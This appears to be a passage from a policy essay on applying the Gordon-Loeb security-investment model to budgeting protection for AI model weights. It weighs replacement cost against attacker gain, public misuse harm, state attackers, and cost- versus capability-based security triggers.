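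Gordon and Loeb also assume that the owner can add security a little at a time, with no fixed costs. A company that has to build an isolated facility before it gets any benefit can't do that.

Gordon and Loeb's formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the defences. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a successful attack loses the owner 10 units and gains the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and, without extra security, has a 75% chance of success. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a security budget of about 1.7 units, but at that level of protection an attacker who can keep trying would still get in 69% of the time. The owner does better to spend 6.9 units and deter the attacker altogether, even though that is 92% of the expected loss in Gordon and Loeb's formula.

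### What replacement cost leaves out

Even with the right curve, the formula gives the wrong budget if the loss estimate is wrong. Gordon and Loeb define the loss as the firm's own, such as the present value of the profits it loses on current and future sales. If someone copies the weights, the owner still has the file and doesn't need to rebuild it.

In the first section's hypothetical case, a developer spent $500 million on a model, and its theft cost the developer $30 million in contracts and the public $200 million in fraud. At a 10% chance of theft, the 37% ceiling is $18 million if the planner uses the development cost, $1.1 million with only the lost contracts, and $8.5 million with the contracts and the fraud. The development cost gives the highest ceiling here, but if the fraud had cost the public $1 billion, the ceiling based on contracts and fraud would be $38 million, about twice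 as high.

The same case shows why the attacker's gain and the owner's loss need separate figures. The theft saved the rival $120 million, so at a 10% chance of success the rival could justify spending $12 million on the attack, more than ten times what the owner could justify spending to prevent it. Ebel and Mitra separate the two amounts for this reason, and the ratio between them affects whether deterrence is worth its cost.

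Avoided cost can also be a poor guide to what a state would pay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", and a government in a military crisis might pay far more for that than it would save on chips. A state may also value secrecy. A new training cluster can be visible from space, and distilling the model means sending queries through the owner's systems, so a state that runs a stolen copy in an existing data centre might escape notice for longer.

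But a state's budget limits what it can do. RAND cites estimates that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in its cyber operations. A single $1 billion operation would cost more than that, however valuable the weights were.

Misuse is the most serious omission, because the harm doesn't depend on what the AI model cost to train. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their formula for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. The formula assumes a risk-neutral owner, who is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Few people would feel that way about a 1% chance of a disaster, so the 37% ceiling doesn't apply to an AI model that could cause one.

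On the formula's second family of curves, the best budget rises with vulnerability at first, then falls back to zero when the information is so exposed that extra spending hardly helps. A company that expects a top-priority state operation to succeed no matter what the company does could reasonably decide not to defend against one. The public might still have a great deal to lose, which is a reason for a government to pay for the protection or help provide it.

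### The case for using it anyway

The one clear advantage of replacement cost is that analysts can calculate it from GPU-hours, rental prices and company accounts, and other people can check the figure. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to estimate the chance of a breach, and that a huge loss is difficult to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the impact of stealing particular research insights. A security team may therefore never get a budget if it waits for a reliable estimate of the harm.

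The figure is also a reasonable estimate of what the weights are worth to one kind of attacker, a commercial rival that would otherwise have built a similar model, because the money the rival saves by stealing them is close to its real gain.

For the owner's budget, a planner can avoid putting an exact price on the harm by working backwards from the cost of the protection. Suppose a $100 million security programme would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 5%. It pays for itself if the theft would do more than $2 billion of damage:

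$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion

The planner then has to judge only whether the combined loss to the owner and the public would be above or below $2 billion, which is still hard but easier than choosing a single figure. Replacement cost is a poor substitute for that loss, because the programme would pass for a model that costs $5 billion to replace and fail for one that costs $45 million, even if both could do the same harm.

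### Cost or capability as the trigger

A company or government could require stronger protection once a model's cost passes a certain level, or once the model can do certain dangerous things. The policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 took the second approach. RAND describes them as matching safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. Developers can revise such policies, so a different trigger may apply to a model trained in 2026.

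RAND's reports don't tie protection to a dollar figure. The report on weights gives danger to public safety as one reason to secure a model. In the later report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a security level based on its own view of an asset's value and the threats to it. Cost could influence that view, but it doesn't determine the level.

A cost trigger would miss some important changes. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 for a reported $294,000, so a rule based only on new spending would have treated R1 as trivial. A fixed threshold would also become less protective every year. If the cost of matching a $100 million model falls to between $10 million and $35 million within a year, a $50 million threshold would cover the original but not an equally capable successor.

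Once others can build an equivalent model cheaply, protecting the original matters less against attackers who could build one themselves. It still matters against a criminal gang without chips or researchers, which would gain a great deal from a stolen copy. Protection matters much less when an equivalent is free to download, and RAND observes that securing particular copies of a public model has no value.

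Cost does have the advantage that a developer knows it roughly before a run starts, but can test the finished model's abilities only afterwards. In 2024 RAND called the assessment of large-scale risks from models a nascent field, and suggested that developers might apply strong security by default to potentially risky models that nobody had yet assessed. Until the tests are complete, an expensive final run would be a reasonable sign that a model belongs in that group.
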